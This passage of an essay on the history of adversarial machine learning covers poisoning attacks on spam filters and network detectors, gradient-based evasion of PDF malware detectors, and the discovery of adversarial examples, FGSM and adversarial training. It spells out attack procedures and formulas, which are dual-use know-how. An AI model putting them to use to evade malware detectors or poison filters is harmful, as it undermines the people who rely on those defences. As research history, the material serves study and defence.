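Each message in the dictionary attack contained either the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't choose the messages' headers and that the victim would correctly label the messages as spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The often-repeated figure of 1% comes from this result, but the messages were enormous. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a defender who checked message sizes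 would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

A focused attack needs fewer words because it is meant to block only one expected email, such as a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words the email is likely to include, such as the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and tried the attack on 20 target emails. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

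Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures how much worse a filter performs after training on a given message and discards the message if the harm is large. This suits the dictionary attack, since each message damages the filter's performance on mail in general. It is less suited to the focused attack, where the damage may show up only when the target email arrives. In a SpamBayes mailing list thread titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he thought he was already doing something similar, by intuition, when he trained his filter by hand.

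### Poisoning other learners

Poisoning can also help an attacker to evade detection later. In their 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms by finding features that all known copies shared. The attacker puts irrelevant features into every early copy of the worm. Polygraph learns to require those features, so it misses later copies that leave them out.

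Huang and colleagues describe a slower attack on a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector learned the usual patterns of variation in traffic across 54 features, one for each link, and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. An attacker who planned to flood one route could first send irregular junk traffic along it, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 3.67% of floods without poisoning, and 28% when the attacker could see the traffic at the point of entry and raised average link traffic by 10% during one week of training. The attacker could also start with a little junk and send more each week, so that each week's retraining prepared the detector to accept the larger amount sent the next week. Huang and colleagues called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale.

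How much poison an attacker needs depends on the learner. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues calculated this for a very simple anomaly detector, which draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the average of its training points and treats anything outside it as suspicious. When it retrains, it accepts only new points that fall inside the sphere, and it keeps all the old ones. To move the sphere towards a harmful point, the attacker does best to place new points at the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to the harmful point. If the average is based on n points, a new point at the edge moves it by R/(n + 1). These shifts get smaller and smaller, and after M attack points they add up to slightly less than R ln[(N + M)/N], where N is the number of legitimate points at the start. To move the centre by D times the radius, the attacker therefore needs

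M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 legitimate points, an attacker needs at least 1,719 points to move the centre by one radius and more than 147,000 to move it by five. The calculation assumes that all new data come from the attacker, which favours the attacker. It also assumes that the detector never discards old data, which favours the defender because old data make the average harder to move.

Kearns and Li proved a more general limit in 1993. If an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training examples and can corrupt them at will, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate of ε. For a 5% error rate, that fraction is about 4.8%. The result covers the worst case and doesn't identify which examples an attacker should add.

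Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov found a way to choose damaging examples for a popular type of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of training examples. Its simplest form is a linear classifier. In its nonlinear form, the score is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 if training example xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and αᵢ, which is often zero, is the weight the SVM gives that example. The kernel k measures how similar x is to xᵢ. A common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when x and xᵢ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

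In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added a mislabelled example to the training set, then moved it in small steps in the direction that most increased the SVM's errors on a separate set of examples. Finding that direction is difficult because each move also changes the boundary that the SVM would learn. They calculated this change from the conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy, and used it to compute a gradient. On small training sets of handwritten digits, a single added example could raise the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though it would matter much less in a large training set.

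### Training for the worst case

Other researchers built the attacker into the training procedure. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis designed an SVM to withstand an opponent who can delete a limited number of features from each message and chooses those whose removal does the most harm. The SVM therefore can't rely too heavily on a few words. In 2009 Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor showed that ordinary regularisation already gives some protection of this kind. If an opponent can move the training points of a linear SVM by a total distance c, the training loss increases by at most c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is a suitable measure of the size of the weights. Under mild conditions, training for the worst possible movement is the same as adding the penalty c‖w‖ to the loss. If the movement is measured in L-infinity, ‖w‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also determines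 how far a small change to every pixel can move a linear score.

These methods treat the attacker's gain as the defender's loss, but a spammer wants to sell something and doesn't care about the filter's other errors. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The defender picks a filter on the expectation that the spammer will choose the most profitable response to it. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues objected that real constraints on attackers were too complicated for existing game-theoretic methods. They preferred to simulate attacks on ordinary classifiers and measure the damage.

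### The PDF detector that seemed hard to evade

Malicious PDF files were a good test case. A PDF can contain scripts, Flash animations and whole programs, which an attacker can use to exploit flaws in the software that opens it. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013), presented at a security symposium, describes a detector that ignored the contents of these parts and used only the file's structure. A PDF is a tree of nested objects, and each of the detector's features recorded a path through that tree.

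Šrndić and Laskov collected 658,763 PDF files from Google searches and from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The files contained over 9 million different paths, of which they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. In the main test, an SVM with an RBF kernel detected 99.89% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.011% of harmless ones. It detected more malicious files than any of 43 antivirus programs, although VirusTotal didn't run those programs with all their detection methods.

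The detector did less well in a ten-week test. Although it was retrained each week on the previous four weeks' files, it caught 87.1% of malicious files overall, compared with 92.8% for the best antivirus program. In one week it missed 1,842 files, more than a third of that week's malicious files, that differed in their bytes but had exactly the same structure. The detector therefore treated them as a single point, which lay just on the benign side of its boundary. It caught a related group of 2,595 files that had 11 more paths, 8 of them strong signs of malice. Šrndić and Laskov thought the files came largely from a single source that was generating variations automatically, which may or may not have been meant to evade this kind of detector.

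They also attacked the detector themselves, but the strongest evasion they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files, or one in 4,000, past the RBF version. They had no mathematical explanation for this "surprising robustness", but suspected that it came from the SVM's nonlinear transformation of the features, which an attacker would find hard to reverse. Biggio and Roli recall that many people at the time were coming to believe that nonlinear classifiers were harder to evade than linear ones.

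Biggio and Roli thought the test had used the wrong attack. The attack was suited to linear classifiers, where an attacker can rank the features by weight and change the most useful ones first. No single ranking works everywhere against a nonlinear classifier, but an attacker can compute a new one from the gradient after every step. The Cagliari group developed an attack based on this idea, and Šrndić and Laskov joined them as co-authors.

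### The gradient attack

Biggio and colleagues begin with a malicious file x⁰ that the detector catches and look for a changed version x that solves the problem

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here g is the detector's score, which is negative for files it classifies as legitimate, d is the distance between the two versions, and d_max is the largest change allowed. Biggio and colleagues' maximum-confidence attack pushes the score as low as this limit allows, because if the score were only just below zero, the defender could catch the file by moving the threshold slightly.

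Following the gradient of g alone can leave the attacker stuck on a flat region where the score is still positive. This can happen in parts of the feature space with few or no training examples, where training hardly determines the score. An attacker using a copy of the detector has a further problem, since the copy and the original are most likely to disagree where neither has seen any data. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards x for resembling known legitimate files:

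F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The kernel k is large when x is close to an example, and h sets how quickly this effect fades with distance. λ sets the weight of the whole term, and setting it to zero removes the term. They called this term the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. It usually makes the attack take a less direct route and need more changes, but it can keep the attack from getting stuck.

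The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at x⁰ and compute the gradient of F.
2. Scale the gradient to length 1 and take a step of size t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers F appreciably.

Suppose x⁰ is (0, 0), the L2 limit is 5, and a step ends at (6, 8), which is 10 away from x⁰. The projection moves the point back to (3, 4), the nearest point within the limit. The attack can then continue along the edge of the region if the score is lower elsewhere on it.

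The perfect-knowledge version of the attack is white-box. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knows only the features and the type of classifier. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on similar files that the target has labelled, then uses the surrogate's score in place of the target's score, g.

In a PDF file, adding content is much safer than removing it, because the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The attack on PDFs therefore had the further constraint x⁰ ≤ x, meaning that no feature could decrease. The features were keyword counts, so d was the number of keywords added. Because the counts were whole numbers, the attacker couldn't take an arbitrarily small step and instead picked the permitted change that best matched the direction of the gradient.

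### Results on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s and then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the SVM classified the result as a 7 with high confidence even though it looked little like one. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The researchers were not trying to keep the changes invisible. Biggio and Roli later described these images as the first adversarial examples on such digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the SVM in the digit test was linear, according to the 2013 paper.

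The PDF experiments did include nonlinear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and repeatedly divided them into 500 for training and 500 for testing. The detectors counted about 100 different keywords. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords. A plot of detection performance against the number of added keywords is a security evaluation curve. Its starting point, with no keywords added, is the ordinary test result, and its slope shows how quickly performance deteriorates under attack.

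The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. The attack usually added the same keyword, /Linearized, repeatedly, because the gradient of a linear classifier is constant. The attacker could also evade the SVM with an RBF kernel, but had to add more keywords. Mimicry made this attack much more successful for some settings of the kernel.

The attack succeeded against neural networks far more often with the mimicry term, which guided it towards legitimate files. Without that term, the networks had looked much more secure, because the score was almost flat for most malicious files and the attack stopped after a few steps. The networks still made mistakes, but the score had too little slope to lead the attack to them, a problem that later researchers called gradient masking.

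Attackers with limited knowledge did almost as well as attackers with perfect knowledge when they trained surrogates on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target. Using the target's labels for these files made little difference in this case, because the target had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Biggio and Roli regard this as the first experiment to show adversarial examples transferring between models, although the surrogate and the target always used the same type of learning algorithm.

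The results disproved the general idea that a nonlinear classifier is safe because its transformation is hard to reverse. They did not directly test the detector that had missed only one malicious file in 4,000. That detector used 6,087 structural paths and a far larger collection of files, whereas the detector tested here used about 100 keyword counts, a representation developed in Cagliari. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Biggio and Roli conclude that resistance to an attack designed for something else is little evidence that a system is secure. Researchers now use the term "adaptive attack" for one designed against the particular defence it faces.

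The attack produced a list of desired keyword counts, and an attacker still had to make a PDF that matched them. Biggio and colleagues argued that this would be easy, since an attacker could add comments to raise the /Comment count or pages to raise the /PageLayout count. They acknowledged that other features, such as counts of short character sequences, would be much harder to translate back into a working file. The same year, *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013), by three of the same researchers, described an attack called "reverse mimicry" that worked the other way round. It started with a harmless PDF and hid malicious content in it while disturbing its structure as little as possible. This defeated several structural detectors without using a gradient.

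Biggio and colleagues suggested making the region a classifier accepts fit more tightly around legitimate examples. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files more closely, and might not be able to do so without breaking the malicious code. They also suggested adding attack samples to the training data, as Lowd and Meek had done with spam. They expected both measures to make the detector block more harmless files.

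### A small community

These researchers met regularly at workshops. According to Biggio and colleagues, a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007 at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It led to a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, edited by Laskov and Richard Lippmann, which included the extended Berkeley taxonomy. From 2008 the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, or AISec, met every year alongside a large computer security conference. The paper by Huang and colleagues grew out of co-author Doug Tygar's 2010 talk there. A workshop on machine learning and computer security took place in 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, though Biggio and Roli date it to 2013, the year its report came out.

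Researchers also moved between the groups. Nelson worked on the taxonomy and the SpamBayes attack at Berkeley, then moved to Tübingen and Potsdam, and co-authored both the SVM poisoning paper and the gradient attack. These researchers published at both security and machine learning conferences. The PDF detector and the first version of the taxonomy appeared at security conferences, the SVM poisoning paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the gradient attack at its European counterpart.

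## How deep learning researchers found adversarial examples, 2011 to 2015

Deep learning researchers found adversarial examples in image recognition, where nobody was trying to evade a filter. A four-person Google team in Los Angeles was working on recognising objects in photographs. Christian Szegedy and Dumitru Erhan were experimenting with deep networks, while the other two used an older method that treats an object as a flexible arrangement of parts. The team's leader, Drago Anguelov, recalled in an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast (*Drago Anguelov*) that the older method was ahead for a while. Then Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with a network now called AlexNet. Until then, according to Goodfellow in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, researchers were more surprised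 when object recognition worked than when it didn't. After AlexNet's win, Anguelov said, no custom solution could beat the deep networks.

### The discovery at Google

By Anguelov's account, the team was trying to build an object detector. A classifier could identify a cat in a photograph but not show where it was. The team planned to use backpropagation to change the pixels until the network no longer classified the image as a cat, expecting the changes to show where the cat had been. Szegedy tried this and reported that it didn't work. The picture looked the same, but the network now classified it as a giraffe or something else. He spent perhaps two months looking for a bug, and repeated the test on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the same result.

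According to Aman Chadha's notes in *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Goodfellow gave a slightly different version in a Stanford lecture. In that version, Szegedy wanted to understand how networks work and was using the gradient to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. In both versions, he expected the picture to change visibly, and it did not.

Accounts differ on when the discovery was made. Anguelov places it in "2013 or so", while Szegedy told Scale AI, a data-labelling company that interviewed him, that he made it in 2011. The earliest written record of it that Goodfellow has is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, his doctoral supervisor in Montreal. The email shows that Anguelov's date is too late, but the only evidence for 2011 is Szegedy's memory. The published experiments on AlexNet must have come after 2011, since Krizhevsky and colleagues presented that network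 in 2012.

Szegedy said he left the results unpublished for almost two years because he was too lazy to write the paper he and his manager had planned, "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then Wojciech Zaremba, at New York University, suggested a joint paper that would combine the blind spots with other people's odd findings about networks. Several of those people dropped out because their findings weren't interesting enough, so the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples, though its title doesn't mention them. Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. One section still has Szegedy's original title as its heading.

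### What a hidden unit responds to

The first of the "intriguing properties" concerns what hidden units represent, not the network's errors. To find out what a unit had learned, researchers used to collect the images that activated it most strongly and look for a common theme, such as white flowers. If φ(x) is the list of activations in one layer for image x, these are the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ picks out unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes all the units in the layer, and found that the images with the largest φ(x)·v seemed to share a theme just as clearly. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single units have no special status.

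The statistician Cosma Shalizi discussed the paper with a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He thought both the old method and the criticism of it were weak, because people are very good at finding themes. In an earlier psychological experiment, people shown random lists of words came up with descriptions such as "related to motel service".

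### The smallest change that alters the answer

The second property concerns small changes to the input. A network has to generalise to images unlike any in its training set, such as a familiar object from a new angle. Researchers had taken for granted that it would at least handle images almost identical to those it already classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the nearest image with a different label. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves the problem

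minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives the altered image. This is a minimum-distance attack, because it seeks the smallest change that alters the answer. The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, since a label either changes or doesn't and so has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem:

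minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The loss is large when the network assigns l a low probability, and c is the weight given to the size of the change to the image. If c is too high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too low, the solution changes the image more than necessary. They searched for a value of c at which the network would give the label l to an image as close to x as possible. For each c, they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard method that chooses its steps by using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a network's loss isn't, so there may be a smaller change than the one they found.

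### Ostriches

In the best-known results, AlexNet classified a set of ordinary photographs correctly but labelled them "ostrich" after the attack. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that they had chosen the examples at random. They measured the distortion as √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), a typical change per pixel value, where x is the original image, x′ the altered image and n the number of values. Over 64 images it averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The attack also worked on a network trained on about 10 million YouTube images, where it made a car detector overlook cars.

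Handwritten digits needed about ten times as much distortion, from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the classifier. The people who made the digits could still read them, but changes of that size are visible. Even with so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% right, while it got none of the adversarial ones right.

A plain linear classifier was about as easy to fool as two neural networks, a result that received little comment at the time. Fooling the linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks. The linear classifier was much less accurate, but it had the same weakness, so the weakness didn't come from depth.

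### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues then gave each model the digits they had altered to fool the others. In the table below, Linear A, B and C are linear classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. Net 100 and Net 200 are neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The autoencoder model first learned to compress and reconstruct the images, then to classify the compressed versions. Each figure is the share of images that the model at the top of the column got wrong.

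| Images altered to fool | Linear A | Linear B | Linear C | Net 100 | Net 200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear B | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear C | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Net 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Net 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
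| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| (random noise) | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| (random noise) | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

Linear C got about a fifth of the digits wrong without any attack, so most of its column means little. The two networks' columns are more informative, because both networks had learned the training digits perfectly and random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either. Images altered to fool Linear A hardly affected them. Net 100 misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool Net 200, but Net 200 misclassified only 6.6% of those altered to fool Net 100. The images made for Linear C transferred best, fooling each network almost half the time, but they were also the most distorted. Random noise with more than twice that distortion fooled the networks in at most 5% of cases.

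In a further test, the researchers split the MNIST training data into halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network with the same design as the first on the second half. Images made to fool the first network also fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for noise of equal size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes from 0.062 to 0.1, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time.

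The rates before enlargement were low partly because the attack looked for the smallest change. Such an attack produces an image only just across the first network's boundary, so it fails on a second network whose boundary is even slightly further away. The enlarged versions show that the networks were vulnerable in a shared direction, even when they had no training examples in common.

### Explanations in the 2013 paper

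Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that the examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which almost never appear in a test set even though one lies near almost every image. They compared this to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a number picked at random will almost certainly not be rational.

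They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives a limit for the whole network. The layers' limits were between 2.75 and 11, and their product was nearly 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this one doesn't prove that they exist, because there may be no change that every layer magnifies to its limit. Shalizi found this part unpersuasive because the limit describes the network's worst behaviour on any possible input, rather than its behaviour near actual images.

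The researchers also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, replacing them as the network changed. The test error of a small digit-recognition network fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement came only when they altered the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. They were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and did not report whether the retrained network was harder to fool.

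The paper has thirteen references, on subjects such as image and speech recognition, word representations and methods for inspecting networks. None is about security. Szegedy and colleagues don't discuss who might make such images or what anyone would gain from it.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks were easy to fool because they were too close to linear, not because they were highly nonlinear, as Szegedy's group had suggested. They also argued that the pockets Szegedy's group had proposed were not needed to explain adversarial examples.

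Suppose a linear classifier tells 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. Every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the classifier gives one image of a 3 a score of 5, which an S-shaped curve converts to a 99.3% probability that the image is a 3. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, each pixel lowers it by 0.025. All 784 together lower it by 19.6, to −14.6, and the probability falls to about one in two million. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by only 0.025 × √784 = 0.7, so the attacker's change is 28 times as effective as noise of the same size. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed images in the attacker's way, the error rate of a real linear classifier of 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

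Designers keep deep networks close to linear. One of the most common types of hidden unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so a network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. Even in networks whose units have S-shaped response curves, designers try to keep them on the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve, because training stalls on the flat ends. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the near-linearity that makes models easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

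To show that adversarial examples do not lie in small, isolated pockets, they moved an image step by step along a straight line in the adversarial direction. The scores for the ten digits changed in long, nearly straight stretches, and once the network misclassified the image, it continued to do so over a wide range. On this view, an adversarial example needs only roughly the right direction and a large enough change, and it transfers between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong about an adversarial digit, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%.

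### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can compute a good attack in one step. The fast gradient sign method changes the image by

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training loss, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the best L-infinity attack on a linear classifier, but for a network it is only a guess based on the slope at the starting point. Unlike the 2013 attack, it doesn't look for the smallest successful change. It also needs only a single gradient, so researchers could now make adversarial examples by the thousand.

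With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a nearly linear design that Goodfellow had helped to invent, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 in every pixel is easily visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that the digits are practically black and white and people can still read them easily.

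For colour photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much smaller change. Their panda photograph became the most famous adversarial example. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network that Szegedy had helped to design, labelled the original "panda" with about 60% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence. This ε matched the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, and they argued that a classifier should ignore anything smaller. Goodfellow explained in his later article that the attack altered the more precise numbers inside the computer by so little that the 8-bit version of the image for publication did not change. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore have removed the attack, which worked only for someone who could feed numbers directly into the network.

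### Later tests of the linear explanation

The linear explanation was influential. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) still called it the most accepted theory, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists later attacks and defences based on it. But it has not held up well as a full account of why adversarial examples exist.

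Tanay and Griffin objected that many linear classifiers are not vulnerable. According to the summary in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the altered images that fool the vulnerable ones look very different from those that fool deep networks, and the changes are hard to call adversarial. Tanay and Griffin thought vulnerability arose where the decision boundary runs close to the data.

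*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of whether a network is linear around an image. If it were, the image and its adversarial version would lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. The line between them crossed many pieces, and more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of linearity. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the fast gradient sign method only needs the gradient at the original image to predict roughly how the output changes along the rest of the line.

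*On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) recounts a finding by Moosavi and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. They observed that training a network on adversarial examples can make it more linear. If linearity were the cause of the problem, a network that had become harder to fool should have become less linear. The slope of the function may matter more than its linearity, because the damage in the sum over 784 pixels depends on the size of the weights. When the weights of a linear function are small, small changes to the pixels have little effect on its output. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to patterns that really do help to predict the label but that people don't use, and the 2024 paper still calls the question open.

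### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it unfair to single out deep networks for criticism. A linear classifier can't give different answers to two training images and also stay constant in the neighbourhood of each. A network with a hidden layer can in principle, but ordinary training doesn't ask it to. They therefore put the attack into the training loss:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

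They set α to one half, giving the original and altered images equal weight. At every training step they generated new adversarial examples against the current network, so the examples matched its current weaknesses. Lowd and Meek had retrained spam filters on disguised messages nine years earlier, but with fixed lists of words.

For a linear classifier with labels y of 1 and −1, the worst-case loss can be written out exactly:

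log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The attack reduces the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, except that its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had proved a closely related result for support vector machines in 2009. Goodfellow and colleagues don't cite that result, and neither their paper nor the 2013 paper cites any security research.

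On unaltered digits, adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs. That was the best reported result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though too close to an earlier result of 0.79% to count as a real improvement.

The effect on attacked digits was much larger:

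| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on attacked digits | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 97.6% | 81.4% |

Training with random noise of the same size did almost nothing, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%. Adversarial examples also transferred less well to the retrained network, which misclassified 19.6% of those made for the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made for the retrained one. Averaging the answers of twelve networks helped very little, as did using a model that learned both to describe the digits and to classify them.

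The 17.9% is the network's error rate against the one-step attack it had trained on. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that attacks using more computation could break this kind of network, and researchers later trained against stronger attacks. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ian Goodfellow*, he said that the gain in accuracy on ordinary images had been repeated several times on MNIST but had not held up on other data or with stronger attacks in training. In those cases, accuracy on ordinary images tended to fall.

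### Fooling images

In December 2014, the same month as Goodfellow's paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described a different kind of mistake. It presented "fooling images", which look like television static or abstract patterns but which a network labels as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues made some of these images by artificial evolution, in which a program randomly varies a set of images, keeps those to which the network gives the highest score for, say, "lion", and repeats this over many generations. Varying the pixels directly produced static, while varying a small network that draws pictures produced regular patterns. They also made fooling images by following the gradient.

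As Shalizi observed, Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest change that alters the label, while Nguyen's looked for the largest change that does not. Fooling images also transferred between networks. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) describes a test with two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Images evolved to fool one could also fool the other.

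Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a classifier trained only to separate classes gives each class a vast region, most of it far from any real example, and is most confident deep inside that region. They tried to fix this by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015), this made an ImageNet network much harder to fool, but an evolutionary algorithm still found unrecognisable images that a digit network accepted with 99.99% confidence. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) reports that the attack on digits still succeeded after 15 rounds of retraining.

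Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that evolutionary algorithms were not needed to make fooling images, except perhaps on ImageNet. They gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. A linear classifier did so for 59.8% of them, and an RBF network for none. To make a fooling image for a particular class, they added one small step along the gradient to an image of random noise. On a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, this worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, but in only 24.7% for airplanes. They attributed these results to linearity too, since a linear score grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

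### Early reception

The 2013 paper reached a general technical audience in May 2014 through a Slashdot post, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, in which mikejuk called the blind spots "frankly astonishing". Goodfellow wrote an article to correct the misconceptions that had spread with the excitement. He acknowledged that adversarial examples hardly ever arise naturally, but argued that they still mattered because training on them could improve accuracy and because some applications face a real adversary, such as a spammer. He told Lex Fridman that he had at first seen adversarial examples mainly as a sign of a big problem with machine learning, and only later came to think of them more as a security liability.

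Shalizi's reading group was less surprised. One member, David Choi, wondered whether the effect was typical of spaces with very many dimensions, where most points lie close to some boundary. Shalizi thought the networks might be doing exactly what they had been trained to do, which was to be right on average over images like those in the training set. Even ten million images leave enormous gaps in a space with so many dimensions, so nothing in the training required smooth behaviour between them. He also wondered how other kinds of classifier would fare and suggested trying the attack on a support vector machine, an experiment Biggio and colleagues had published the year before.

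## The two attacks of 2013 compared

Both groups in 2013 turned the search for a fooling input into an optimisation problem, but each fixed the quantity that the other optimised. Let x⁰ be the original input, x the altered one, d(x, x⁰) the distance between them, and g a score that a detector must bring below zero before it accepts an input. For such a detector, Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-distance attack is

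minimise d(x, x⁰) subject to g(x) < 0,

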